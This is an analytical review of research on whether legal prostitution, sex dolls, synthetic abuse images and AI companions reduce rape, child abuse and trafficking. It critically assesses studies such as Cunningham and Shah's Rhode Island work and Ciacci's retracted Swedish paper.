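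Because only Rhode Island changed, the researchers compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states. In the 2014 version, the mix for rape is 60% South Dakota, about a quarter Idaho and 16% Iowa. The researchers chose these weights to match Rhode Island's population and its rape rate in selected years from 1979 to 2003. Rape rates rose in all four states before 2003, but only Rhode Island's then dropped sharply.

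To judge whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the comparison for 41 other states as if each had changed its law in 2003. Only Arkansas differed more from its own mix, relative to how closely the mix had matched it before, and rapes rose there. A state would rank in the top two of 42 by chance about 5% of the time.

South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa are an odd match for a small, densely populated state on the Atlantic coast. The mix for gonorrhoea is completely different, and Louisiana makes up more than half of it. The World Bank's *US Law and Order Edition* called the study brilliant but expressed reservations about this point. There is less reason to expect places with so little in common to keep following the same trend.

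### Testing the objections

*Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?* (Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed criticism. It argues that the study uses the wrong date for legalization, because indoor prostitution became legal in 1980. Donna Hughes, who co-wrote the paper, sits on the board of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against the sex trade.

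The critics are right about the statute. A federal judge wrote in December 1980 that the legislature appeared to have decriminalised the act itself. Maggie McNeill, who writes in support of sex workers' rights, also disputes that the decriminalisation was accidental, according to Reason's *Maggie McNeill on How the Study Linking Prostitution, Rape, and STIs*. But Cunningham and Shah describe the 1980 amendment themselves. Their argument depends on when the market changed, and advertising changed straight after the 2003 ruling.

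The change may have been less sudden than it seems. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had already read the law narrowly in 1998, and Kiselica had seen prosecutors repeatedly drop charges against his clients before 2003. If police and prosecutors had struggled to enforce the law for years, the ruling changed less than a switch from illegal to legal would have, and a 30% fall in rape is harder to explain.

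Cunningham and Shah used rape figures going back to 1960 to build their comparison, so Lachapelle and colleagues' further claim that the study ignored 23 years of data is mistaken.

Their point about 2003 is stronger. Police recorded 39.3 rapes per 100,000 people in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The unusually high 2003 rate exaggerates the 40% fall the following year, but the 2004 rate was still 22% below the average for 2001 and 2002.

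Both rates had also been rising before the ruling. In the 2014 version's smoothed figures, rapes per 100,000 people rose from 26 in 1995 to 41 in 2003, and gonorrhoea cases per 100,000 women rose from about 26 in 1995 to 45 in 2002. If both rates fell from these peaks by the estimated amounts, they would reach about 28, close to their mid-1990s levels. The ruling may therefore have coincided with the end of a temporary rise. Cunningham and Shah chose comparison states with similar rises to guard against this, but if rates rose for different reasons in different states, they would not necessarily fall at the same time.

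Lachapelle and colleagues add that a safer sex trade should also have reduced chlamydia, yet recorded chlamydia kept rising from 2003 to 2009. This objection is weaker, because Cunningham and Shah had explained that most chlamydia infections cause no symptoms, so people keep having sex and spread the disease widely. Gonorrhoea is more noticeable and stays concentrated among people with many partners. In a 1992 national survey, people who had sold or bought sex were more likely than others to have had gonorrhoea, but no more likely to have had chlamydia.

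If legal sex work had been preventing rapes, they should have risen again after the 2009 ban. Cunningham and Shah found no matching rise. They point out that people expected the ban, as campaigners had been pushing for it since 2005. In their website data, reviews of Rhode Island sex workers dropped after the ban but returned to the national growth trend by 2012. If the ban shrank the market only briefly, it was a weak test of whether legal sex work prevents rape.

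### Did men turn from rape to paid sex?

If the ruling did reduce rape, it may have done so in ways other than giving potential rapists another outlet. Police might have had more time for other crimes, but a separate unit dealt with massage parlours, and the number of officers did not change. Sex workers might have become safer, since they could call the police and their employers could pay for guards and cameras. Cunningham and Shah think this effect was small, because sex workers had reported few of the rapes against them. Once their work was legal, they should also have been more willing to report rapes, which would have raised the recorded number.

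The remaining explanation is substitution, which Cunningham and Shah consider likely but call speculative. They cite a documentary in which a Rhode Island sex worker says she believes her clients would otherwise have raped other women. They also use the 1992 survey, in which 16% of men overall had paid for sex, and men who admitted forcing a woman to have sex were 18 percentage points more likely to have paid than other men. The survey shows that some men do both, as common liability would predict, but gives no evidence that one replaces the other.

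The timing also fits poorly with substitution. In Providence, the state's largest city and the centre of its sex trade, recorded rapes fell sharply between 2003 and 2004. But the number of advertisers did not double until July 2004, and the researchers found no newspaper report of the legal change before 2005. If substitution alone explains the result, men who would have committed nearly a third of the state's reported rapes must have gone to massage parlours instead, many of them within about a year.

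### Sweden's ban on buying sex

Sweden took the opposite approach in January 1999, when it made buying sex a crime but left selling it legal, a policy now called the Nordic model. If paid sex replaces rape, rapes should have risen. In *Banning the purchase of sex increases cases of rape*, published in March 2024, the economist Riccardo Ciacci reported that they rose by 44% to 62%.

He used monthly police figures for 21 regions and a method called regression discontinuity in time, which compares the months just before a change with the months just after and assumes that everything else changes smoothly. His equation included a time trend, an indicator for the ban (0 until December 1998 and 1 from then on), and separate indicators for each region, each calendar month and each year.

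The indicators for 1999 and every later year add up to the indicator for the ban, so no data could separate the two. When variables overlap perfectly, a statistics program drops some of them to produce an answer. Here it dropped the indicator for December, among others. Slides by Adema, Folke and Rickne for a talk, *Does banning the purchase of sex increase cases of rape?*, show that in the full sample the "effect of the ban" was then the ordinary seasonal difference between December and January.

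The critics had been suspicious of Ciacci's result because recorded rapes were flat around 1999. Ciacci's theory was that the ban made paid sex more costly, but police issued only ten fines for buying sex that year. By the critics' estimate, the expected cost to a buyer was about a tenth of a US cent.

The journal asked three economists to judge the dispute. One was Scott Cunningham, whose own Rhode Island result pointed the same way as Ciacci's. In June 2024 they reported a "fundamental error" but no misconduct (Flores-Lagunes 2024, *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci*). They thought a correct estimate would probably be smaller and less precise, and suggested giving Ciacci a chance to test this. They also criticised how his critics had treated him on social media.

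Ciacci published his tests in March 2025 as *Additional evidence on the effects of banning the purchase of sex*. The large effect held in some versions of the analysis, but it lost statistical significance when he weighted regions by population or used the number of rapes instead of its logarithm.

Two months later, *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* (Adema, Folke and Rickne, 2025) reported similar faults in the original paper's four other methods. One method used distance to airports as an instrumental variable, but Ciacci's coding left out five of Sweden's six largest airports. The journal had declined to publish this re-analysis, but in June 2025 it retracted Ciacci's paper on the recommendation of its publisher, Springer Nature.

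Ciacci disagrees with the retraction. He told Retraction Watch (*Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction*) that a result can fail some tests without being "incorrect", the word in the retraction notice. He believes online pressure drove the decision, which the publisher denies. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, concluded that the journal had followed due process. His university found methodological errors but no misconduct.

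Ciacci (2025), in *Re-Analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)*, responded to the criticisms and again found a large effect. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), in *Still no reform effect, just overfitted control functions and inflated precision*, replied that Ciacci's time trends were flexible enough to fit random variation in the data. Their slides show that one such specification also produces large "effects" at many dates when no law changed.

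*No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, a peer-reviewed replication of both of Ciacci's papers, was published in May 2026. It ran the analyses as his papers described them and found no evidence of an increase. Ciacci maintains that the remaining coding dispute concerns a typing error in his description, and that the critics concede in their appendix that a correct analysis can produce large estimates. Some versions can, but the method also finds effects at arbitrary dates, so its results give no basis for choosing among the versions.

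He is right that a fragile result does not prove the ban had no effect. The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and monthly counts are noisy. A rise of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed, but a rise of 44% should have been visible in the raw figures.

Another study of Sweden, *Prostitution and Violence* (2019), reported that the same ban increased violence against women, mostly in the home. Perrotta Berlin, Immordino and colleagues (2023) withdrew their own paper after finding a coding error.

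### Comparisons across Europe

*Do Prostitution Laws Affect Rape Rates?* (Gao and Petrova, 2022) avoids relying on a single reform by comparing 31 European countries from 1990 to 2017, of which eight liberalised prostitution and six prohibited it. In a summary of the same title for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Gao and Petrova report that recorded rapes fell by about 3 per 100,000 people after liberalisation and rose by about 11 after prohibition, relative to countries that changed nothing. The average rate was 9, so the estimated rise after prohibition was larger than the average rate itself.

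Other crimes, such as homicide and burglary, did not change. Gao and Petrova take this as evidence that nothing else drove the result. This helps rule out general changes in crime or policing, but not changes in how countries define and record rape, because those affect only the rape figures.

Changes in how countries define or count rape can have a large effect on the figures. An anonymous data scientist noted in a letter to the journal (Retraction Watch, *JLE reader questions*, 2023) that recorded rapes in Sweden rose by about 25% after the law reclassified some sexual assaults as rape. In United Nations data, Spain's rate was 3.09 per 100,000 in 1994, missing for the next three years and 15.07 in 1998. A change in counting is a far more likely explanation than a fivefold rise in rape after Spain began legalising prostitution in 1995. Because so few countries changed their laws, how a study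 handles the data from one or two of them could alter the result.

The data scientist also found that rape rates in the study did not match the official sources it named, and the journal's editor declined to investigate, according to Retraction Watch's *Editor won't investigate data concerns*. Until someone resolves the mismatch, there is little reason to trust the size of these estimates.

Evidence from Dutch cities is more convincing because it compares places under the same national law and police system. Paul Bisschop, Stephen Kastoryano and Bas van der Klaauw compared nine cities that opened legal street prostitution zones (*tippelzones*) with other large Dutch cities between 1994 and 2011. Recorded sexual abuse and rape fell by about 30% to 40% in the first two years after a zone opened. The fall lasted only where cities licensed the women who worked in the zones.

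The zones gathered street workers in places that officials supervised, so the fall may reflect better protection for the women who sold sex rather than a change in what their clients would have done elsewhere. The importance of licensing also supports this explanation, since a licence does little to make paid sex more available.

A study of New York reports a similar pattern for strip clubs, an outlet that does not involve intercourse. According to The College Fix's *Criminal justice professors challenge claim strip clubs reduce crime*, Ciacci and Maria Micaela Sviatschi found in 2021 that sex crime fell by 13% per police precinct a week after a club opened. Former police officers who had handled the data argue in *No, this paper on strip clubs and sex crimes was never gonna* (2023) that the records cannot show what the study set out to measure. They say the journal's editors and the researchers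 treated this objection as a complaint about noisy data.

The results from Rhode Island and the Dutch zones have held up best to criticism. Recorded rape fell by about a third in both, and no critic has shown that either fall was due to errors. But the results cover only one state and nine cities, and neither study observed whether men bought sex instead of committing rape. The claim that restricting paid sex increases rape has much weaker support, because it rests largely on the Swedish papers and the European comparison.

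### Legal prostitution and trafficking

Trafficking means recruiting, moving or holding people by force, deception or abuse of their vulnerability in order to exploit them. Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2013), in *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?*, explain why legal prostitution could either increase or reduce it:

trafficked sex workers = all sex workers × share who are trafficked

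Legalisation expands the market for paid sex (the scale effect) because clients and sellers no longer fear prosecution. It should also reduce the share of sellers who are trafficked (the substitution effect), because a legal business that employs trafficked people risks its legal status and can recruit willing workers more easily. The share won't fall to zero, because pimps can keep more of a trafficked person's earnings and there may be too few legal residents willing to do the work.

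Suppose an illegal market has 10,000 sex workers and grows by half when it becomes legal.

| Market | Sex workers | Share trafficked | Trafficked people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Legal, weak substitution effect | 15,000 | 15% | 2,250 |
| Legal, strong substitution effect | 15,000 | 12% | 1,800 |

In this example, trafficking falls only if legalisation brings the trafficked share below 13.3%. If a market doubled, as massage parlour advertising did in Rhode Island, the trafficked share would have to halve to keep the number of victims constant.

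Cho and colleagues compared up to 150 countries and found that those with legal prostitution reported larger inflows of trafficked people, which suggests that the scale effect is stronger. The result held across their statistical models. In earlier work, Jakobsson and Kotsadam found the same association in 31 European countries, while Akee and colleagues, who studied trafficking between pairs of countries, found no effect in their main analysis.

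The data can't settle the question. Trafficking is a hidden crime, so nobody knows the true number of victims in any country. Cho and colleagues used a United Nations index that rates reported inflows from 0 to 5, based on publications by 113 organisations between 1996 and 2003. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice as many victims as a score of 2. The index also gives each country a single score for the whole period, so researchers cannot use it to compare trafficking before and after a country changed its law.

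Reported trafficking also depends on how well countries detect it. Countries with active police, charities and journalists will find more victims, and if they are also more likely to have legal prostitution, legalisation will appear to increase trafficking even if it doesn't. Legalisation could itself change detection, by making victims less afraid to seek help or by giving police fewer reasons to enter brothels.

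The scale effect is plausible, given the growth of Rhode Island's market, but its size relative to the substitution effect is unknown. Cho and colleagues also measured only cross-border trafficking, which leaves out people trafficked within their own country. Even a reliable estimate would not settle whether to ban the trade, because a ban also restricts the freedom of people who choose to sell or buy sex, as Neumayer (2013) notes in *There is a complex relationship between legalised prostitution and human trafficking*.

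## Do sex dolls and synthetic images divert people from sexual offending?

Unlike paid sex, using a sex doll involves no seller whom traffickers could exploit, so if men used dolls instead of committing rape, nobody else would be harmed. Some writers make the far more contentious argument that the same reasoning applies to dolls that resemble children and to computer-generated images of child abuse. The evidence for all of these is more limited than for paid sex, and most of it comes from anonymous surveys of volunteers.

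### Men who own adult dolls

Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls*, compared 158 male owners of adult dolls with 135 men who owned none. They recruited the owners through online forums and the non-owners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The men read five scenarios of sexual assault or harassment and rated, from 1 to 7, how aroused they would be, whether they would act the same way and how much they would enjoy it. Owners averaged 1.74 and non-owners 1.82, a difference that chance could easily explain.

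Harper and colleagues nevertheless report that owners were less inclined to sexual aggression. That result comes from a regression that held 19 other characteristics constant, including attitudes to women. Owners were more likely than non-owners to see women as sex objects, to feel entitled to sex and to think women can't be understood or trusted. The regression therefore compares owners with non-owners who share those attitudes. This is reasonable if men with those attitudes are more likely to buy dolls. But if owning a doll makes the attitudes worse, the adjustment leaves part of the harm out of the result.

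Harper and colleagues also tested whether the link between doll ownership and aggression depended on each trait they had measured. Owners scored lower on aggression than non-owners only among men who did not see the world as dangerous, or who did not think the male sex drive is uncontrollable. Men who held these beliefs strongly were more inclined to aggression, and among them owners and non-owners scored about the same. If dolls gave dangerous men a safe outlet, the gap should have been widest in this group. But with some 17 traits tested, chance alone would produce about one such pattern.

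The study's recruitment and exclusions may have made doll owners look less aggressive than they are. The advertisements presented the survey as a check on whether public beliefs about doll owners were accurate, which gave owners a reason to appear harmless. The researchers also dropped 32 forum participants who had skipped the questions on aggression, whereas everyone from Prolific answered them. If the people with the most to hide were the most likely to skip those questions, the owners' average is too low. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study*, a critique of research on dolls and sex robots, adds that such samples are small and that the forums are aimed at current or prospective owners. Men who have sold their dolls or gone to prison are therefore unlikely to be on those forums.

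Surveys like this can show why people own dolls and that many owners report little interest in sexual aggression, but they can't show how common offending is among all owners or whether a man's behaviour changed after he bought a doll.

*Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024) describes an earlier online survey by the same German researchers. The 224 doll users surveyed, some attracted to adults and some to children, reported less masturbation and pornography use since acquiring a doll. But people remember the past imperfectly, and those pleased with an expensive purchase may give it too much credit. Another study by the researchers found that owners who saw their dolls as more human-like were more hostile to women. Desbuleux told PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be* (2022) that the cause was unclear.

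*Prevalence of first- and second-wave digisexualities in Germany* (Desbuleux, Desbuleux and Fuss, 2025) looked beyond the forums, using a national online survey of 3,564 people. According to a summary by Culture Reframed, which campaigns against pornography, 3.9% of them, or about 140 people, had used realistic dolls or robots. Users scored higher on a measure of compulsive sexual behaviour. This need not contradict the volunteers' accounts, because people with strong compulsions may be more likely to buy dolls and may then improve. A shared underlying vulnerability could also lead to both doll use and compulsive behaviour.

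### Dolls that resemble children

Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, set out three models of how these dolls might affect abuse:

- They lower the risk, because they satisfy a desire that a man might otherwise act on.
- They raise the risk, because use strengthens the attraction or the beliefs that excuse abuse, until he seeks contact with a child.
- They make no difference to the risk, and serve other purposes such as companionship.

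The protective model can apply only to abuse that stems from sexual attraction to children. Desbuleux and Fuss point out that many people who abuse children have no sexual preference for them, and that abuse often expresses dominance or a failure of self-control.

In *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (2019), Brown and Shelling reviewed the evidence on child sex dolls for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body. They found almost no studies of doll use, so they relied mainly on research about abuse images. They found no evidence that the dolls had therapeutic benefit, and no studies that directly tested whether using them leads to abuse. They still thought it "reasonable to assume" that the dolls could make abuse more likely by dulling users' sense of the harm abuse causes.

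Harper and Lievesley object that the review treated two untested ideas unequally. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but lawmakers also have to weigh the harm to children if allowing the dolls turns out to increase abuse. The philosopher Litska Strikwerda would ban the dolls unless research shows that they protect children. John Danaher, also a philosopher, prefers careful experiment to immediate prohibition when data are missing, though he accepts that some uses may be wrong in themselves.

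Harper and Lievesley then collected the first data on owners. They surveyed 85 men who owned a child-like doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll, all from online forums. Not everyone answered the questions about offending since the age of 18.

| Self-reported offence | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual activity with a child | 15 of 74 (20%) | 16 of 102 (16%) |
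| Sex with someone who did not consent | 10 of 74 (14%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Obtaining or viewing indecent images of children | 36 of 74 (49%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Nottingham Trent University's *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?*, a summary of the study from March 2026, reports similar offending in both groups and no clear support for either the protective or the harmful model. But the groups were too small to establish that the dolls make no difference. By a rough calculation, the true rate of sexual activity with a child could be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 16 points higher among owners than in the other group. The questions also covered a man's whole adult life, so they don't separate offences committed before he bought a doll from those committed afterwards.

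Doll owners reported less willingness than non-owners to abuse a child in hypothetical scenarios, averaging 1.42 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.05. Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered those questions, and Harper and Lievesley know of no research linking the scale to actual offending.

The summary also repeats a finding that owners expected to enjoy abuse more than non-owners did, although it aroused them less. In the simple comparison, owners expected to enjoy it less (2.37 against 3.16). They expected to enjoy it more only in a regression with 20 predictors and at most 79 men, which produced some odds ratios in the thousands. A regression with so many predictors and so few cases is unreliable, so we can probably learn little about owners from this result.

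The same study found that 79% of the non-owners were interested in having a doll. A legal product could therefore reach many men who don't have one now, so even a small effect on each of them, good or bad, would matter.

### Laws against child-like dolls

By 2024, Australia, Germany and Denmark had explicitly banned childlike sex dolls, according to Desbuleux and Fuss. Possession in Australia carries up to 15 years in prison. Norway treats the dolls as child abuse material under its existing criminal law. Britain uses old customs laws against importing and selling them, but possession is legal. The United States has no federal ban, though some states have banned them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to ban them in 2018, which included a finding that possession of the dolls correlates with involvement with child abuse images. Brown and Shelling note that this finding rested on opinion.

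Legislators justify bans as protecting children, avoiding making abuse seem normal, or upholding public morals. Data on offending are mainly relevant to the first aim. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sell a product that presents children as sexual objects can support a ban without evidence about reoffending.

Germany's July 2021 ban on childlike sex dolls could serve as a natural experiment, but so far the evidence comes from the people it affected. *Berichtete Konsequenzen des Verbots von Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* (2024) analyses written statements by 40 of them. They most often described harm to their mental health. Some reported looking at abuse images again, and a few said they were more likely to offend against children. The study had no comparison group, and the participants wanted the law repealed or had reason to. Desbuleux and Fuss add that only a few participants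 had given up their dolls, so many of the reported effects may stem from fear of prosecution rather than the loss of an outlet.

### Abuse images and contact offending

The claim that images can prevent abuse rests largely on a study of police records from the Czech Republic. Under communism the country banned all pornography. After the revolution of 1989 pornography became widely available, and possessing child abuse images was legal until 2007. The researchers found that reported child sexual abuse was lower on average after 1989 than before, while robbery and other violent crime rose. They concluded that images had replaced some abuse, and suggested that artificial material might do the same without using real children.

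The main weakness is that reported abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for unknown reasons. When a series is falling steadily, its average after any date is lower than its average before. Suppose reports fell by exactly 20 a year, from 1,200 in 1974 to 540 in 2007. The average would be 1,050 up to 1989 and 710 afterwards, even though nothing happened in 1989.

Reports of child abuse rose again, with peaks in 1995 and 1998. The researchers attributed the later rise to a government campaign against child prostitution, and part of the increase after 1989 to false accusations in custody disputes. These explanations may be right, but attributing the falls to images and the rises to other causes is inconsistent. The study had no comparison country and did not measure how many abuse images were in circulation. The end of a police state may also have changed how willing people were to report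 crimes.

Researchers have studied whether offenders view images before they commit contact offences, meaning the physical abuse of a child. Brown and Shelling report that police often find image collections among contact offenders, but that typically fewer than 7% of people caught with images go on to an officially recorded contact offence, depending on how long researchers follow them. Both findings can be true if far more people view images than commit contact offences. For example, if 100,000 people view such images, 2,000 commit contact offences and 1,400 do both, then 70% of contact offenders are viewers, but only 1.4% of viewers are contact offenders.

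The 7% figure is probably too low, because offenders admit to more offences in anonymous surveys than their records show. The figure also doesn't show what effect viewing has. Some offenders abuse a child first and collect images later, and people with a strong attraction to children may do both. Prichard and Spiranovic, who reviewed this research for an Australian royal commission, found a relationship between viewing and abuse but no direct evidence that one leads to the other.

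Evidence that most viewers do not go on to commit contact offences doesn't show that the images act as a substitute, because nobody knows how many of them would have committed such offences without the images. Images of real abuse are not a safe outlet, because each one records a crime against a child and people who seek them out help create a market for more. If such images did prevent some abuse, they would do so by displacing harm onto the children in them.

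### AI-generated images

Synthetic images seem to avoid this objection. The argument is that viewers could switch from real abuse images to computer-generated ones, made without any child taking part, and no one would be harmed. This assumes that viewers would use synthetic images instead of real ones, not in addition to them. The stronger claim, that synthetic images would also prevent contact offending, depends on a protective effect that the Czech study did not establish.

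Critics reply that real children are often involved in synthetic images, because offenders alter pictures of children they know and because the system that generates an image may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. They also argue that police have to work out whether the child in an image exists and needs rescuing, which leaves less time for helping real children. This harm would occur even if every viewer of synthetic images had given up real ones.

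The third reply is that supply creates demand. In 2004 the Australian government defended its ban on computer-generated abuse images by arguing that their availability "can fuel further demand for similar material", which could lead to more abuse of real children. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down a federal ban on virtual images made without real children. It reasoned that virtual images indistinguishable from real ones would drive the real ones from the market, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child. Neither the Australian government nor the court had data on what viewers do.

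The ruling left in place a ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, and in 2003 Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist. British law has treated realistic computer-made images much like photographs since 1994. The same legal reasoning has been applied to dolls. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 review of research, found three papers on regulating child-like dolls. All three called for a ban, arguing that depictions of sexualised children do harm even when no child takes part in making them.

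We can't tell which of the two predictions is right from counts of AI-generated images, such as those of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet. These counts measure how much material analysts find. To test substitution, researchers would need to know whether people who use synthetic images look at fewer real ones than they otherwise would. Since AI tools became available in many countries at about the same time, there is no obvious comparison group.

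### Online therapy as an alternative

Unlike dolls and synthetic images, therapy has been tested in a randomised trial as a way to reduce this harm. In 2022, Lätth and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute published a trial of Prevent It, an eight-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for people who view child abuse images. The participants were anonymous, and most had no convictions. The researchers assigned 76 of them to the course and 78 to a placebo programme, without telling them which they had received.

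The trial's main outcome was the time participants said they had spent viewing such images in the past week. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration*, a systematic review that calls the trial the first of its kind, reports that this time fell significantly more in the therapy group. *Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* describes the difference as small. Like the doll surveys, the trial relied on self-reports, but both groups had the same reasons to understate their viewing. It did not establish whether the therapy prevented contact offences.

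Therapy is much harder to judge without a comparison group. Germany's Dunkelfeld project treats people attracted to children who want help to avoid offending. Desbuleux and Fuss describe a six-year follow-up in which 85.7% of participants said they had offended after therapy. Nearly all of these offences involved images, and 4.2% of those who offended admitted abusing a child. Nobody knows what the same people would have done without treatment, so these figures don't show that it failed.

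Desbuleux and Fuss suggest testing dolls inside treatment programmes of this kind, where therapists could monitor participants and researchers could look for benefit or harm. This would require a special licence in many countries. Prevent It showed that random assignment is feasible with this population. *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)* describes another Swedish trial, in which men with pedophilic disorder received either a hormone-blocking drug or a placebo.

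The larger obstacle is that child abuse, the outcome that matters most, is too rare for a small trial to measure. Suppose 5% of participants would abuse a child over the following years without a doll, and having one reduced this by a quarter. A trial would need roughly 4,200 men in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than 50 times as many as in Prevent It. If dolls instead increased abuse by a quarter, about 50 more men would abuse a child in the doll group than in the control group.

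## Would AI companions reduce sexual exploitation?

People who defend dolls as a safer outlet usually hope to prevent assaults. Some advocates of sex robots and AI companions also claim that machines will draw customers away from the sex trade and so leave traffickers with fewer victims. This claim long predates chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation. The AI researcher David Levy predicted in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that by 2050 people would have sex with robots, fall in love with them and marry them. In The Irish Times' *Sex robots*, he argues that robots will eventually cost less than paying a person for sex, so fewer people will visit sex workers and trafficking will fall. In the same article, Sergi Santos, a Spanish roboticist who makes a talking doll called Samantha, says the answer to trafficking is to "make people spend the money on the doll".

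The most detailed version of the claim that artificial partners would reduce sexual exploitation is fiction. In *Robots, men and sex tourism*, Yeoman and Mars (2012) imagine Amsterdam in 2050, where the city has licensed a club with about 100 androids in response to uncontrolled trafficking and untreatable infections. Entry costs €10,000, and the club and its imitators end the city's trafficking problem. Yeoman and Mars acknowledge in the abstract that the paper "pushes plausibility to the limit", and they present no data on whether buyers would switch to androids. Mars was more cautious in an interview quoted in The Week's *Why the world might need robotic prostitutes*, saying that prostitution "won't be thwarted by robot alternatives", though good ones might make exploitation less profitable.

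Sellers of AI girlfriends now make a similar claim about online sex work. A 2025 Guardian article, excerpted in Information for Practice's *'Obedient, yielding and happy to follow'* (2025), reports that they present their products as an improvement on webcam sites, where real women undress for customers and some are exploited.

The best-known opponent is the ethicist Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, she argues that men who buy sex treat the seller as a thing, and that machines modelled on prostitution would reinforce that attitude. She adds that substitution has already failed, since vibrators and dolls have long been on sale and prostitution has not declined.

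Cox-George and Bewley, two British doctors, looked for evidence on the health effects of sex robots and found no primary data. Their 2018 medical journal editorial, *I, Sex Robot*, advises against using the robots in treatment until somebody has tested the supposed benefits. They consider it speculative whether a market in robots would reduce violence or "drive further exploitation of human sex workers", according to Medical Brief's *Health-related claims for 'sexbots' misleading*. Reason's *There's 'No Evidence That Having Sex With Robots Is Healthy'* objects that there is no evidence of harm either, because robots of this kind barely existed. That is true, but doctors normally expect evidence that a treatment works before they recommend it. Prohibiting a product for personal use, however, requires a much stronger case than regulating it, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg argue in *Should we campaign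 against sex robots?*.

### What Danaher's paper argues

Journalists have often presented the philosopher John Danaher as a supporter of the claim that sex robots could reduce trafficking. Metro US's *Sex robot brothels are coming to a town near you* credits his 2014 paper with the idea that robots could "even stamp out sexual slavery and human trafficking". LADbible's *Weird robot brothels could soon be a thing and we're all invited* (2016) quotes him as calling robots "good substitutes for human prostitutes" and says it is obvious which side he favours.

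In *Sex Work, Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*, Danaher (2014) considers whether robots will displace sex workers or sex work will survive, and does not choose between the two hypotheses. The case for displacement assumes that whatever leads people to buy sex could also lead them to robots, and that robots have advantages over people, such as legality. The case for survival is that most people would rather have sex with a person, and that automation in other industries will push more workers into sex work, one of the few trades where customers prefer humans. He cites a 2013 poll in which 9% of respondents said they would have sex with a robot and 81% said they would not, but warns that people may not admit they would.

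The paper's claim about trafficking is narrower than the headlines suggest. Danaher lists trafficking among the worries that a customer could avoid by choosing a robot. He doesn't predict that it will fall, and he later objects that such worries have not stopped people from buying sex. The lines in LADbible match the half of the paper that sets out the case for displacement. Even Metro US later quotes him as "a little bit more skeptical" than Levy.

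His argument about supply also complicates the claim. If AI destroys other jobs and some people who lose them turn to sex work out of need, AI could enlarge the trade even as companions draw customers away from it.

### Five conditions

For AI companions to reduce exploitation in the sex trade, all of the following have to hold:

- Companions offer what people who buy sex are looking for.
- Those people use companions.
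- They then buy less sex, and companions don't create as many new purchases as they remove.
- The fall reaches people whom traffickers coerce, as well as willing sellers.
- No new harm outweighs the gain.

Advocates have concentrated on the first. Levy, as summarised by Danaher on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, gives four reasons why people pay for sex: the feeling of a mutual bond, variety, freedom from complications, and lack of success in finding partners. In 2014 Danaher thought robots could easily address all of these except the bond, for which the technology was too crude. Chatbots are now good at seeming attentive and affectionate, but they have no body.

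Many users also seem to want something other than what the sex trade sells. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, found that sex was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. Sexual use is probably more common than this suggests, because people may avoid discussing sex with strangers and a post about romance can mention sex in passing. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman and Andreou, 2026) found that Character.AI users wanted intimate role-play with young, masculine characters who held power over them. In research on prostitution, by contrast, the typical customer is a man who pays a woman and usually holds the power.

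Richardson doubts that a machine could satisfy some of these men. In her view, part of what they enjoy is controlling another human being, and a machine has no will to overcome. Danaher and colleagues reply that she generalises from the worst customers. They cite research in which only a minority of clients were violent and many were looking for intimacy. If they are right, companions have a better chance of replacing some paid sex, but mostly among the customers who do the least harm.

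### Do users buy less?

PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* reports that almost 19% of adults in a US survey by Willoughby and colleagues had used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and 7% had masturbated while chatting with one. These figures don't show how many of the users also pay for sex.

There appear to be no data from 2025 or 2026 on whether people who use sexual or romantic chatbots buy more or less sex or pornography. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* found no reliable account even of how and why people have sexual chats with AI. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a 2026 review, describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and limited to observational studies.

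The closest evidence is about pornography. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed users' own accounts of chatbot addiction, some of which described sexual chats as a substitute for pornography. Unlike with ordinary pornography, users could shape the scene and felt included in it. But these users felt addicted, and a substitute that someone uses compulsively may take up more time than the thing it replaced. Of the 633 people in *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* who had watched pornography, 76% often saw images of real people, 4% often saw AI-generated images, and 60% had never seen an AI-generated image. AI images had therefore not displaced real performers for most of these viewers, though a single survey can't show whether the share of AI images is growing.

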